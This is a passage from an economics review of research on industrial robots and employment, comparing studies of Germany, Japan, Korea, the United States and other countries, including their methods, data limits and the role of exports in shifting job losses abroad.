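The number of people in simple manual jobs stayed the same, but turnover rose. Hiring for these jobs rose by roughly a fifth in the year of adoption, and departures rose by about a sixth, although the latter increase is only weakly significant. Deng and colleagues also found that more older workers left. This need not contradict the finding that incumbents stayed longer, since Dauth and colleagues followed people who were under 45 and already settled in their jobs. The departures in the plant data may include retirements, resignations and temporary staff whose contracts ended.

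Demand may explain some of the growth. A plant with many orders has reason both to buy a robot and to hire, so Deng and colleagues say that their estimate for total employment is probably too high. The number of young workers was already 8% higher, relative to the other plants, in the year before the robots arrived. The study also follows plants for only a short time and excludes every plant that already had robots in 2014, which probably includes most of the big car factories behind the county results.

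### How young workers could gain in some plants and lose overall

Deng and colleagues suggest that plants without robots account for the difference. Suppose an industry employs 100 young people, 30 in plants that adopt robots and 70 elsewhere. If the adopters increase their young workforce by 13%, they employ about 34. If the other plants lose orders to them and their young workforce shrinks by 10%, they employ 63. The industry now employs 97 young people, fewer than before, even though the plants that adopted robots employ more.

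Benmelech and Zator (2023), in *Robots and Firm Investment*, found that German firms bought robots when they had trouble finding workers and added employees afterwards, but total employment in the industries and regions exposed to robots fell modestly.

Deng and colleagues' evidence for the explanation is that the number of young workers fell by about 4% in the plants without robots. But in the same plants, the number of workers aged 35 to 54 fell by about 5%, and the number aged 55 to 65 rose by more than 20%. The German workforce was getting older. Some of the fall in young workers came from people turning 35, and competition from robot users may have played no part.

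Deng and colleagues defend their comparison by saying that too few plants adopted robots to have much effect on the others. If so, the adopters of 2015 to 2018 can't have caused the other plants to hire fewer young people. That explanation works better for the period that Dauth and colleagues studied, when robots spread through the car industry for twenty years and heavy users had time to take business from their competitors.

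A simpler possibility is that the two studies describe different plants at different times. A plant that buys its first robot is often growing and needs people who can learn to run the new equipment. A car factory that has had robots since the 1980s and adds several hundred more may have no reason to grow, and may shrink its workforce by not filling vacancies. If so, young workers would miss out on jobs at established robot users rather than at plants without robots.

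Young entrants seem to have lost out because firms find it easier not to hire someone than to dismiss someone, rather than because robots could do more of their work. Deng and colleagues used a survey of German workers to estimate the share of each age group's work that robots could do, and found about 19% for young, middle-aged and older manufacturing workers alike. The plant survey's robot data go back only to 2014, so they can't show which factories stopped hiring in the twenty years before that.

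## Why did cheaper robots go with more jobs in Japan?

German counties that gained robots lost factory jobs and gained service jobs, but in Japan the factories themselves seem to have gained jobs. Adachi and colleagues (*Journal of Labor Economics*, 2024) studied the years 1978 to 2017 and found that industries where robot prices fell faster bought more robots and also employed more people than they otherwise would have. The result holds up under several checks, but it depends heavily on the choice of years, and other Japanese researchers disagree about factory jobs.

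### Using prices instead of robot counts

To separate the effect of robots on jobs from that of rising sales, Dauth and colleagues used robot purchases in other European countries as an instrument for robot purchases in Germany. Japan adopted robots at least ten years before any other country, so there was no comparable country to use, and Adachi and colleagues used robot prices instead. Rising sales may lead a car maker to order more welding robots, but the car maker can't easily lower their price.

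The prices come from the Japan Robot Association's annual survey of the country's robot makers. Since 1978, the association has recorded the number and total value of robots they shipped to each industry for each application, such as welding or assembly. Dividing the value by the number gives an average price.

Welding robots became steadily cheaper as robot makers replaced hydraulic drives with electric motors and improved the controls, while the price of assembly robots fell much less. Between 1978 and 1982, makers of cars and other transport machinery spent 46% of their robot budgets on welding robots and 7% on assembly robots. Makers of electrical machinery, which includes electronics, spent 3% on welding robots and 76% on assembly robots. The price of the robots car makers used therefore fell much more than the price of those used by electrical machinery makers.

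Adachi and colleagues calculated each industry's robot price from these early budget shares:

change in industry's robot price = sum over applications of (early budget share × change in that application's price)

If welding robots became 10% cheaper and other robots stayed the same price, the average robot price would fall by about 4.6% for car makers and 0.3% for electronics makers. The share of each robot type stays fixed at its early value in each industry, so an industry's later success can't change it.

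The study compares 13 industries, twelve in manufacturing and one for everything else, over eight five-year periods. It adjusts for the age, sex and education of workers, for imports and offshoring, and for investment in software and other intangible assets. Because it also removes lasting differences between industries and anything that affected all of them at once, its estimates are relative. Factory employment in Japan was shrinking for much of this period, so a "gain" can mean that an industry lost fewer workers than the others.

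### Larger output and more workers

A 1% fall in an industry's robot price went with 1.54% more robots and 0.44% more employment, so 1% more robots went with about 0.28% more employment.

Adachi and colleagues attribute the extra jobs to the productivity effect. In data up to 2012, each 1% fall in robot prices went with a 0.62% rise in output. The evidence that product prices also fell is weaker. They fell by 0.26% when electrical machinery was excluded because of its unreliable price series, but there was no detectable fall when it was included.

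Even a 0.26% fall in product prices is surprisingly large, because robots made up only a small part of an industry's costs. Making them 1% cheaper could not by itself cut product prices that much. Adachi and colleagues argue that robots became more capable as they became cheaper, so falling robot prices also reflect growth in what robots can do. This is plausible, but it means the 0.44% rise in employment includes the effect of better robots as well as cheaper ones. A subsidy that made existing robots 1% cheaper would probably raise employment by much less. Falling robot prices may also reflect other technical progress in the same industries.

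In the final paper, the group found that sales within Japan rose by 0.83% for each 1% fall in robot prices, with no detectable rise in exports. Before testing this, they had suggested in a 2021 column for RIETI, a research institute linked to the Japanese government, that cheaper production had helped car and electronics makers export more.

### Could growing demand have driven both?

A boom in car sales could still create a false link if robot makers used the extra orders to develop cheaper welding robots. This is a real risk, since makers of electrical and transport machinery together bought about two thirds of the robots sold in Japan in 2017. Adachi and colleagues recalculated the employment gain in several ways:

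- With prices calculated only from other industries' purchases, it was 0.53%.
- With the prices that foreign buyers paid for Japanese robots, it was 0.41%.
- Without electrical machinery and transport machinery, it was 0.83%.
- With one application left out at a time, it ranged from 0.33% to 0.51%.

Dropping the two big robot-buying industries is the most convincing check, because the remaining industries were too small to affect robot prices. Using export prices is less convincing, because Japanese companies made robots for both markets, and any savings they made during a boom at home could have lowered prices for foreign buyers too.

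These checks can't rule out that industries which weld a lot did better for some other reason. Welding robots have about 40% of the weight in the estimate, and 13 industries allow few independent comparisons. *Robot, Employment, and Population* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2019) found that electronics employment fell in many regions between 2002 and 2017 while transport machinery employment held up. Foreign competition may explain much of that difference, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate is larger without electrical machinery.

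The size of the effect also depends on how one measures the price, because a robot sold in 2017 could do far more than one sold in 1978. When Adachi and colleagues adjusted for quality, a 1% fall in price went with only 0.02% to 0.04% more employment. This is partly because the adjusted price fell much further, so each 1% is a smaller share of the total fall. Cheaper robots still went with more jobs, but 0.44% is not a general rule for how many.

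### Which years the result depends on

Japan installed robots fastest in the 1980s, when its economy was booming, but Adachi and colleagues' estimates for shorter periods suggest that the boom does not explain the result. The ranges below are based on their standard errors.

| Period | Rise in employment for a 1% fall in robot prices | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–2017 | 0.44% | 0.29% to 0.58% |
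| 1983–2017 | 0.41% | −0.01% to 0.84% |
| 1988–2017 | 0.56% | −0.04% to 1.16% |
| 1978–2012 | 0.22% | −0.17% to 0.61% |
| 1978–2007 | 0.11% | −0.40% to 0.62% |
| 1983–2012 | 0.00% | −0.45% to 0.44% |

Dropping the 1980s leaves the estimate about as large, though less precise. Dropping only the last period halves it and leaves it indistinguishable from zero. The study therefore provides little evidence that cheaper robots raised employment during the boom. The gain appears once the data include the 2010s, when the number of robots in Japan was no longer growing quickly and factories had been shedding workers for two decades.

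The last period also has the weakest data. Kikuchi, Fujiwara and Shirota (2023), in *Automation and the Disappearance of Routine Work in Japan*, point out that some industry data, including capital figures, are missing for 2017, and that Adachi and colleagues filled the gaps with a placeholder value. The placeholder probably didn't produce the result, because the full-period estimate is 0.47% when adjusted only for workers' age, sex and education, which need no placeholder. Still, the finding covers forty years and depends too much on the last five.

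### Robots and local employment

Adachi and colleagues also compared about 250 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, over periods of 15 years. They used the fall in robot prices to isolate the part of robot growth that local demand did not cause. The paper's introduction gives the employment gain from one more robot per 1,000 workers as 2.2%, and its main results table gives 1.9%. The other estimates from the same analysis are:

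| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +1.9% | +0.1% to +3.8% |
| Manufacturing employment | +5.9% | +2.0% to +9.9% |
| Other employment | +0.8% | −1.1% to +2.7% |
| Population | +1.8% | +0.1% to +3.5% |
| Hours per worker | −1.9% | −2.9% to −0.9% |
| Hourly pay | +4.0% | +2.3% to +5.7% |

This is nearly the reverse of the German pattern. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparable estimate for the United States was a fall in total employment of about 1.6%.

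The Japanese estimate is hard to take literally. If one more robot per 1,000 workers raises employment by 1.9%, each robot adds 19 jobs, compared with a net 0.3 in Germany. Robots probably explain only part of the Japanese gain, and the rest may come from other strengths of the regions and industries that used them.

Most of the gain in jobs came from a larger local population, which grew almost as much as employment. The share of residents with a job hardly changed. In the RIETI column, the group compares robots to magnets that keep workers from leaving. If a young man stays in Toyota City to work in a car plant instead of moving to Osaka, employment is higher in Toyota City but may be lower in Osaka, and Japan as a whole may gain no jobs.

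Hours per worker fell almost exactly enough to offset the rise in the number of workers, so the total amount of work done in these regions stayed about the same. Each worker still earned about 2% more, because hourly pay rose by more than hours fell.

Two earlier regional studies by the same group found less favorable results. *Adoption of Automation Technology and Labor Substitution* (Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues, 2019) found a positive link with manufacturing employment but no clear link with total employment. The other, a 2019 study of articulated robots, which have at least three rotating joints and move somewhat like a human arm, covered 2002 to 2017 and used German robot purchases as its instrumental variable. Employment rose in regions that gained these robots, but population rose more, so the share of people with a job fell.

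### What other Japanese studies found

Kikuchi and his co-authors used the same robot data for 1982 to 2012. To remove much of the effect of booming demand, they subtracted the robots that each industry would have added if its robots had grown in line with its output. They estimated that the employment rate fell by 0.13 percentage points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, but they could not distinguish this from zero.

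The kind of work did change. The share of workers in routine occupations, such as machine operation and other factory work, fell by 1.7 percentage points, while the share in professional, office and sales occupations rose by 1.3 points. Manufacturing's share of total employment fell, because routine factory jobs lost 0.9 points and other factory jobs gained at most 0.3. Non-routine service jobs gained 1.4 points.

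This result looks more like Germany's than like the 5.9% gain in manufacturing jobs. Part of the difference may come from the data, since Kikuchi and colleagues' sample ends in 2012 and leaves out people who mainly study or keep house. Both groups agree that manufacturing activity grew, and Kikuchi and colleagues estimate that the number of manufacturing establishments rose by 8%. The two groups disagree about whether activity grew enough to keep manufacturing's share of jobs from shrinking.

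Arai, Fujiwara and Shirota (2021), in *Robot Penetration and Task Changes*, found a similar shift inside industries. They scored each industry by the tasks in its mix of occupations. As robots spread, routine manual tasks declined and analytical and interactive tasks grew. If displaced workers had moved to similar jobs elsewhere in the industry, the scores would not have changed. The displacement effect therefore occurred in Japan too, even where total employment grew.

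In *Robots and industrial labor*, Dekle (2020) used industry data for 1979 to 2012 to separate three effects of robots on jobs. The displacement effect was not statistically significant. The productivity effect within an industry was positive in some estimates, and the effect of higher output across the whole economy was positive in all of them. In an Econbrowser blog post, Dekle calculated that a fifteenfold rise in robots per worker raised total employment by about half a percent, or roughly 300,000 jobs.

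He calls this fairly large, since by his estimates it more than offset the jobs lost to Chinese imports. But it is small when spread over 33 years. It also depends on the economy-wide effect, which is the hardest effect to attribute to robots, because robots and national output grew together in the 1980s for many reasons.

The least favourable evidence comes from individual firms. Ni and Obashi (2020), in *Robotics Technology and Firm-level Employment Adjustment in Japan*, followed manufacturers with at least 50 workers from 1996 to 2017. More robots in a firm's industry went with more jobs gained in the firm's growing divisions and more lost in its shrinking ones, but the losses were larger. Using North American robot deliveries as an instrument, they estimated that a doubling of deliveries lowered a firm's yearly employment growth by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points.

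This does not necessarily contradict the industry results. Ni and Obashi knew how many robots each industry bought but not which firms bought them, so some of the shrinking firms may have lost orders to competitors with robots. Their data also start after the first big wave of robots.

### Early adoption and home-made robots

Adachi and colleagues attribute Japan's early adoption of robots to employment practices at large manufacturers, especially lifetime employment, which gave workers less reason to resist. The early start did not come from better technology. American robots were more advanced in the early 1970s, and Kawasaki Heavy Industries built Japan's first industrial robot in 1969 under licence from the US company Unimation.

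Managers at three robot makers also said that robots cost no jobs, though their companies have an interest in saying so. The robots took over unpleasant work, too. According to Kawasaki's company history, one early spot-welding line did the work of ten experienced welders per shift, in a job that Japanese workers considered hard, dirty and dangerous.

Japanese companies made 98% to 99% of the robots that Japan bought between 1996 and 2017, and Japan still produced 46% of the world's robots in 2022. Very few people build robots, though, and when Adachi and colleagues removed them from the employment figures, the estimate stayed at 0.44%. The robot industry mattered more as a supplier of cheap machines to other factories than as an employer.

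### Who gained

In the comparison of industries, cheaper robots went with more employment for men and women, for graduates and non-graduates, and for younger and older workers. In the comparison of regions, employment rose by about 2.5% for people with only a high-school education and by 2.2% for people aged 35 or under, but by a statistically insignificant 0.5% for those aged 50 and over. Hourly pay rose for every group, by between 3.4% for people with only a high-school education and 5.0% for the young.

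The change in work was also concentrated among younger workers. Kikuchi and colleagues found that the share of people aged 25 to 44 in routine occupations fell by 2.2 percentage points. Their estimate for those aged 45 to 64 was a fall of 0.8 points, but it is much less certain. Workers without a university degree shifted away from routine work, while graduates did not. As in Germany, young workers seem to have done most of the adjusting, but the pay figures suggest that in Japan this did not lower their pay on average.

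Averages can hide a shift to worse jobs. Non-regular workers (part-time, fixed-term and agency staff) usually earn less than regular employees and are easier to dismiss. Their share of Japanese employees rose from about 15% in 1984 to about 35% in 2012, according to the government's Labour Force Survey. Kikuchi and colleagues found no sign that robots contributed, since the share of regular workers did not fall in regions with more robots. But they left out people who mainly study or keep house, and so missed many part-timers.

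Adachi and colleagues do not separate workers by contract, so part of the fall in average hours could come from firms hiring more part-timers. Ni and Obashi's firm data combine part-timers with regular staff, so a factory that replaced ten regular workers with ten part-timers would show no change in employment.

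## Did robots cost jobs in Korea, the country with the most robots per worker?

Robots probably reduced hiring in Korean factories, but there is no clear evidence that they did so across the whole economy. The evidence for Korea is weaker than for Germany or Japan. Most of it covers only the years since 2010, and much of it comes from a business survey in which many firms with robots seem to have reported having none.

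Korea had 38,000 industrial robots in 2000 and 300,000 in 2018, according to *Industrial Robots Act as a Constraint on Real Wage Growth*, Jang's newspaper report on a Bank of Korea study. Between 2010 and 2019, Korea's car and electronics industries each added roughly 180 to 190 robots per 1,000 workers, many of them in new battery, chip and display factories. The German car industry added a little over 100 per 1,000 workers in twenty years.

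### Fewer openings in factories

*The impact of robots on labor demand* (Hyejin Kim, 2024) compared Korean cities much as Dauth and colleagues compared German counties, but counted job vacancies instead of jobs. Vacancies fall as soon as a factory stops replacing people who retire, so they are a good guide to new workers' job prospects. The vacancies come from WorkNet, a state-run job site with about a quarter of the online market.

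Each additional robot per 1,000 workers between 2010 and 2019 was associated with 2.6 percentage points less growth in manufacturing vacancies and 2.5 points less growth in vacancies for routine jobs. The median city gained 2.1 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies about 5.5 points less growth in factory vacancies. Factory vacancies in the average city fell by 44%, so robots would account for roughly an eighth of the decline.

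Kim found no detectable effect on total vacancies, or on vacancies in services or non-routine jobs. But manufacturing accounted for 43% of vacancies in 2010, so a 2.6-point loss there should lower the total by about one point unless other sectors make up for it. Kim's main estimate for services is slightly positive, but the true effect could easily be zero. Either services made up the difference, or total vacancies fell by too little to detect.

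In Germany, the offsetting jobs were mostly in firms that serve other businesses. Kim suggests that industrial robots do not create demand for service work in Korea, but the data may miss some of that demand. Compared with the whole economy, WorkNet lists too many factory and blue-collar jobs and too few for highly skilled people. A car plant in the south-east may also buy its IT services from a company in Seoul, and a comparison between cities would not link those jobs to the plant's robots.

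Kim used robot purchases in Singapore as the instrument because robots had spread there at a pace similar to Korea's. But both countries export electronics, so a worldwide boom or slump in chips could affect factories in both, which weakens the instrument. Vacancies were not already growing more slowly in the cities that later gained robots, so an existing decline cannot explain the result, though a new shock after 2010 could. Kim's conclusions held under the stricter standard errors that had made the German job losses statistically insignificant.

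Kim also found fewer vacancies for routine office work, which industrial robots cannot do. Factories with fewer workers may need fewer clerks, or office software may have spread in the same places at the same time. In the second case, the estimated effect of robots includes some of the effect of software.

Two other studies found similar results for factory work. In *Robotization and Labor Market Dynamics in South Korea*, Cho and Laurentsyeva (2021) followed occupations from 1998 to 2019 using a household survey. They measured each occupation's exposure by how closely its description matched the wording of robot patents. Employment fell in the more exposed occupations, but only after 2010, when robots were spreading fastest. Average wages did not fall. Cho and Laurentsyeva do not claim that robots caused the decline, and factory occupations could have shrunk for other reasons, such as production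 moving abroad.

The second study, published by the Bank of Korea in 2021, compared industries from 2010 to 2018. Real wage growth was about 0.3 points lower for each one-unit increase in its measure of robot use. Cho and Laurentsyeva report that the study also found employment growth 0.1 points lower, while Jang reports that it found employment growth 0.1 points higher. The lower figure seems more likely, since both accounts describe the study as evidence that robots replace workers, but confirming it would require checking the Bank's own text.

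Whether the estimated effect is positive or negative matters more than its small size suggests. If the unit is one robot per 1,000 workers, as in the American research that the method comes from, an industry that added 180 robots per 1,000 workers could have lost or gained up to 18% of its employment.

### Why studies of firms disagree

Three studies use Statistics Korea's Survey of Business Activities, which covers firms with at least 50 regular employees and has recorded since 2017 whether they develop or use robots. The Bank of Korea's research institute published the first, by Jeong Sora, a doctoral candidate at the University of Seoul. Asia Economy describes it in *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. The second, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, covers only manufacturers. The third is Park and Shin (2024), in *Artificial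 Intelligence and Robots*.

| Study | Firms | Employment at firms with robots, compared with other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong, in Asia Economy | 8,771, all industries | Growth about 2% lower, and 4.2% lower among firms with 300 or more employees |
| *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* | About 4,000 manufacturers | 2.4% to 3.3% lower |
| Park and Shin | All industries, each adopter matched with similar firms | Higher for some adopters, otherwise no clear difference |

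Jeong's estimate depends on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, employment grew by an average of 0.9% at firms with robots, only 0.2 percentage points less than the 1.1% average across all firms.

The study of manufacturers holds each firm's sales constant, which largely explains its negative result. The productivity effect works through extra sales, so holding sales constant removes it and leaves mainly the displacement effect. By the study's estimates, a firm would need roughly 10% more sales to make up for the jobs lost. Some firms with robots may well have increased their sales by that much.

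Park and Shin paired each firm that adopted robots with firms of similar size, productivity and industry that never did, and compared their growth without holding sales constant. Firms that adopted robots in 2017 had more permanent staff three years later, and those that adopted in 2018 had more after one year. But these are two significant results out of as many as fifteen comparisons, so one or both could be chance. The matching also used firms' size before adoption but not their growth, so a growing firm that bought robots could be paired with a stagnant one.

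A more serious problem for all three studies is that their survey seems to miss most robots. Only 2.9% of Korean manufacturers reported developing or using robots in 2022, about half the rate among electricity and gas suppliers. In Germany, which has far fewer robots per worker, 8.2% of manufacturing plants had robots in 2018, even counting very small plants. The Korean questionnaire lists robots among the technologies of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", alongside blockchain and virtual reality, so a firm with ordinary welding robots may have answered no.

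Many long-standing robot users are therefore probably in the comparison group, while a firm that only designs robots counts as an adopter. The survey provides some evidence about firms that recently took up what they regard as advanced robots, but little about the 300,000 machines that made Korea the world leader.

### Robots that save little

Korean firms may have bought some robots to avoid hiring, even where the robots hardly improved production. Park and Shin suggest that firms wanted to limit the influence of unions. Another possible reason, given in the study of manufacturers, is seniority pay, which makes long-serving workers expensive because wages rise with years of service. Robots bought for these reasons could be what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which displace workers without lowering costs much.

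Park and Shin's productivity figures fit this explanation loosely. Output per worker rose a year after adoption at firms that adopted robots in 2017, but fell at those that adopted them in 2018 and 2021. Government policy may have added to the problem. Korea gave firms a tax deduction for investing in automation, which it reduced in 2017, and such a deduction makes it worthwhile to buy machines that would otherwise be barely profitable. None of these studies has data on why individual firms bought robots, so the explanation remains a guess.

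### Pay, safety and the labour share

Most of the evidence links robots to lower wages, but the effects are small. In the study of manufacturers, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of an industry's firms with robots was associated with hourly wages about 0.27% lower the following year. That share did not exceed 6% in any industry, so the implied loss is at most about 1.5%.

Robots may affect pay differently at large and small firms. Even a cheap robot costs around 30 million won, more than 20,000 US dollars, so most buyers are large companies, which already paid about twice as much per worker as small ones. In *로봇 도입과 기업 규모에 따른 임금 격차*, an article for the state-funded Korea Labor Institute, Bang (2021) tested whether robots widened this gap and found no clear effect in manufacturing as a whole. In cars and electronics, however, a 1% increase in robot installations was followed about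 two years later by pay rising 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points more at large firms than at small ones.

Nationally, however, the pay gap between large and small manufacturers has not widened. Korean firms installed about 3,800 robots in 2004 and 37,800 in 2018, while pay at large manufacturers went from 2.1 times that at small ones to 2.0 times. Bang's figures are also averages per worker, so a large firm that stops employing its lowest-paid staff will appear to have raised wages.

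Very little is known about what robots did to the labour share in the industries that use them. Among the firms Park and Shin matched, only those that adopted robots in 2021 showed a significant change, and their labour share rose. Workers probably did not gain from this, because output per worker fell at the same firms that year, and labour's share rises automatically when output falls and pay stays the same.

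*Robotization and Labor Supply in the Context of a Dynamic Monopsony* (Saade, Alexiou and Belghitar, 2022) examines employers' power to set wages. An employer can pay people less than they produce if few of them would leave over it. As robots spread in manufacturing between 1999 and 2019, factory workers' decisions to quit and leave employment became more sensitive to wages, while those of workers in other sectors became less so. In the paper's model, this means that employers outside manufacturing gained power over pay and factory employers lost some. That would shift part of the burden of robots to service workers, but this is an inference from how people quit, not a measurement of the labour share.

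Korean workers did gain in safety. A Bank of Korea paper found that regions with about 10 more robots per 1,000 workers had 8% fewer injuries per 100 workers (reported in Lee 2023, *Robots can reduce workplace injuries by 8%*).

### Insiders and outsiders

Some Korean workers have much more to lose from robots than others. Regular employees of the large business groups, such as Hyundai and Samsung, have open-ended contracts and high pay that usually rises with seniority. Many are also in a union at their own company, such as Hyundai's, which in 2026 opposed the company's plans for humanoid robots. According to government statistics, over a third of workers in workplaces with 300 or more employees belong to a union, compared with almost none in those with fewer than 30.

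This group excludes the staff of small suppliers and, as in Japan, non-regular workers. Non-regular workers made up about 38% of Korean employees in 2024 and earned a little over half as much per month as regular ones, partly because many work short hours. Subcontractors' staff may work inside a large company's plant, sometimes on the same assembly line as its regular employees. In 2000, Hyundai Motor and its union agreed to guarantee regular workers' jobs while letting in-house subcontractors provide up to 16.9% of the production workforce. An arrangement like this lets a company cut subcontracted workers when it automates, without dismissing any of its own employees.

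Suppose a car maker employs 1,000 people and uses 300 subcontract workers. It buys robots that do the work of 100 people, ends the contract for 100 subcontract workers and hires 20 technicians. A survey of firms will show that its employment rose by 2%, while the number of people working in the plant fell by 6%, from 1,300 to 1,220. If the subcontractor is large enough to be in the survey, it will count as a firm without robots that lost staff, and the car maker will look even better by comparison.

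The Korean studies cannot show how often this happens. Park and Shin separated permanent from temporary staff and found no sign that firms with robots cut temporary jobs. But the survey they used counts anyone with a contract of a year or more as permanent, so someone on a one-year contract is in the same category as a Hyundai worker with a job until retirement. The car maker's figures leave out subcontractors' employees.

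Kim's vacancy data come closer, because they include any employer in a city that advertises on WorkNet, whether or not it owns a robot. Large groups tend to recruit through their own websites, so part of the fall in factory vacancies may have been at their suppliers. Kim breaks the results down only by industry and occupation. WorkNet's advertisements also record contract type and firm size, and splitting the results by these would show which kinds of openings disappeared. None of these Korean studies follows individuals from employer to employer, as Dauth and colleagues did in Germany, so they cannot show what happened to the subcontract workers themselves.

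## Did export success matter more than institutions?

Job guarantees like those of Hyundai's regular workers affect who within a country is harmed by automation. Exports might explain why the total harm was small, which the guarantees don't. If robots make German cars cheaper and more people in France or the United States buy them, German plants need more workers, and some of the job losses fall on French and American plants instead. If this is right, Germany, Japan and Korea kept so many factory jobs partly because some of the losses happened in other countries.

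The three countries sell a lot of robot-made goods abroad. Germany exports about three quarters of the cars it builds, Korea about two thirds and Japan about half. Total exports equal a little over 40% of GDP in Germany and Korea, just over 20% in Japan and 11% in the United States.

### The American contrast

The United States sells most of its output at home and imports more cars than it exports. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, when the country added about one robot per 1,000 workers. They used the same method as Dauth and colleagues in Germany, but their instrument was robot growth in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in adopting robots. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that they thought it a poor guide to American factories.

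One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. That is about six fewer jobs per robot, compared with a net gain of 0.3 in Germany. Zones with high exposure to robots did no worse than others between 1970 and 1990, so the losses did not continue an older decline.

Only about a third of the American job loss was in manufacturing, or two to three factory jobs per robot, which is not much more than the German estimate of 1.7. The countries differed much more outside manufacturing, where American construction firms, shops and personal services also cut jobs, probably because local people had less to spend, while German business services grew.

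For the United States as a whole, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a smaller loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 in total, because cheaper goods and higher profits also benefit people in other regions. This estimate assumes, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of a task by 30%. Their model includes trade between American regions but not with other countries, an omission that would matter far more for Germany.

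Chung and Lee's *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (2023) studied American commuting zones again for 2005 to 2016, in five-year intervals. Robots reduced employment and wages in the earlier intervals but raised both in the later ones. Each robot added 13 to 16 jobs in the later period, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF, *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs* (2023). Chung and Lee attribute the change mainly to the car industry, where they think automation created new tasks as well as raising productivity.

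A gain of 13 to 16 jobs per robot is about as hard to take literally as the gain of 19 in Japan. American car makers cut hundreds of thousands of jobs around the 2008 financial crisis and rehired many people afterwards, so regions with car plants would have gained both robots and jobs during the recovery even if the robots created no work. The crash may also have exaggerated the earlier losses, though it can't explain Acemoglu and Restrepo's main result, which uses data from before or around the start of the crisis. American labour law hardly changed between 2005 and 2016, so a change in institutions is unlikely to explain why the effect turned positive, but a recovery in demand could.

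### Averages across countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007. According to VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, they found that robots accounted for 15% of productivity growth and raised wages, with virtually no effect on total employment. Low-skilled workers lost work. Comparisons like this can overstate how much robots help employment. If a French car maker loses an order to a German one with more robots, the German gain and the French loss both make robots look good for jobs.

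In *Robots vs. Workers*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025) pooled 644 estimates from 33 studies and found a minimal average effect on employment, though the effect was worse in the United States and in manufacturing. After they corrected for a bias towards publishing negative wage results, the average effect on wages was also negligible. Another review of 52 studies, described by its authors in Asia Times, also found an average wage effect close to zero. These averages make it unlikely that robots reduce employment everywhere, but they can't show why some countries do better than others.

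### Jobs taken from competitors

Studies of firms give the best evidence that automation moves jobs from one employer to another. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they employed a fifth of the workers. Hours worked at these firms grew about 11% relative to similar firms, or about 5% when firms are weighted by size. The robot buyers that exported also lowered their prices, as the export explanation requires.

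The study then measured what share of each firm's market belonged to robot users. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%. In the average industry, robot adoption rose by 20 percentage points. The study estimates that growth at the adopters added 0.7% to industry employment while losses at their competitors took away 3.9%, a net loss of 3.2%. Competitors lost more jobs than adopters gained because adopters needed fewer workers to make the same goods. The estimate leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

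Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, found a similar pattern in Spain between 1990 and 2016. In their VoxEU column, they estimate firms that adopted robots increased employment by about 10%. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost 10% of their jobs. Exporters were more likely to buy robots because they could spread the gains over more customers.

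Dutch and American studies have similar findings. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) estimate in *Robots and Workers* that Dutch firms that adopted robots expanded employment by about 4% while their competitors shrank. *Robots and Work* reports that between 2010 and 2022, employment rose 15% at American plants that adopted robots, fell at those that didn't, and hardly changed in the industry as a whole.

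Even the adopters' gains may not come from the robots. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, used French customs records from 1994 to 2013 and found that firms imported robots after several years of growth, and that their lead in employment over other firms then shrank. They also compared firms by how many of their workers had replaceable jobs at the start and how well their industry suited robots, neither of which a surge in orders can change. Firms more exposed to automation by these measures lost more jobs. The data exclude France's two biggest car makers, so the result may not hold for the heaviest robot users. If it does, growing sales explain both why exporters bought robots and why they kept their workers.

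Robots can also take jobs in other countries. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) studied Mexican regions that made goods for the United States between 1990 and 2015. It calculated each region's exposure to American robots from the industries it exported in, how fast those industries adopted robots in the United States, and how much they had relied on Mexican imports. American robots lowered the share of people in work in the average exposed region by 0.43 percentage points, or about 270,000 jobs nationally. Exports and the number of export plants fell by similar proportions.

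Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, also found that American robots reduced Mexican exports. One more robot per 1,000 American workers lowered the growth of exports per worker by 6.7%. But they found no effect on wage employment, perhaps because they covered only 2004 to 2014 and measured exposure differently. The loss of Mexican exports is therefore better established than the loss of jobs. I know of no comparable estimate of how many jobs German, Japanese or Korean robots eliminated abroad.

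### Why every country can't gain this way

The model in Bonfiglioli and colleagues shows when a firm that automates will add workers. Suppose machines already do a share κ (kappa) of its tasks. If the firm automates one more percentage point of them, its employment changes by roughly this percentage:

(ε − 1) × ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − κ)

Here ε is again the response of sales to price, and w/r is the cost of a worker divided by the cost of a machine that does the same work. The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect.

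A car maker that automates alone wins customers from other car makers, so its sales respond strongly to price. Acemoglu and Restrepo, following research on trade, use an ε of 5 for the same kind of product from different places. With that value, if the car maker's workers cost twice as much as machines and machines do 30% of the tasks, its employment rises by about 1.3% for each extra percentage point of tasks it automates (4 × 0.69 − 1.43).

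If every car maker in the world automates equally, their prices fall together and none wins customers from the others, so their sales grow only if people buy more cars in total. Even with an ε of 1, well above Bessen's recent estimate of 0.15 for American cars, employment falls by about 1.4% for each extra point of automation. Employment would rise only if ε were above about 3, as it was in the early car industry. The formula leaves out any jobs that buyers' savings create in other industries.

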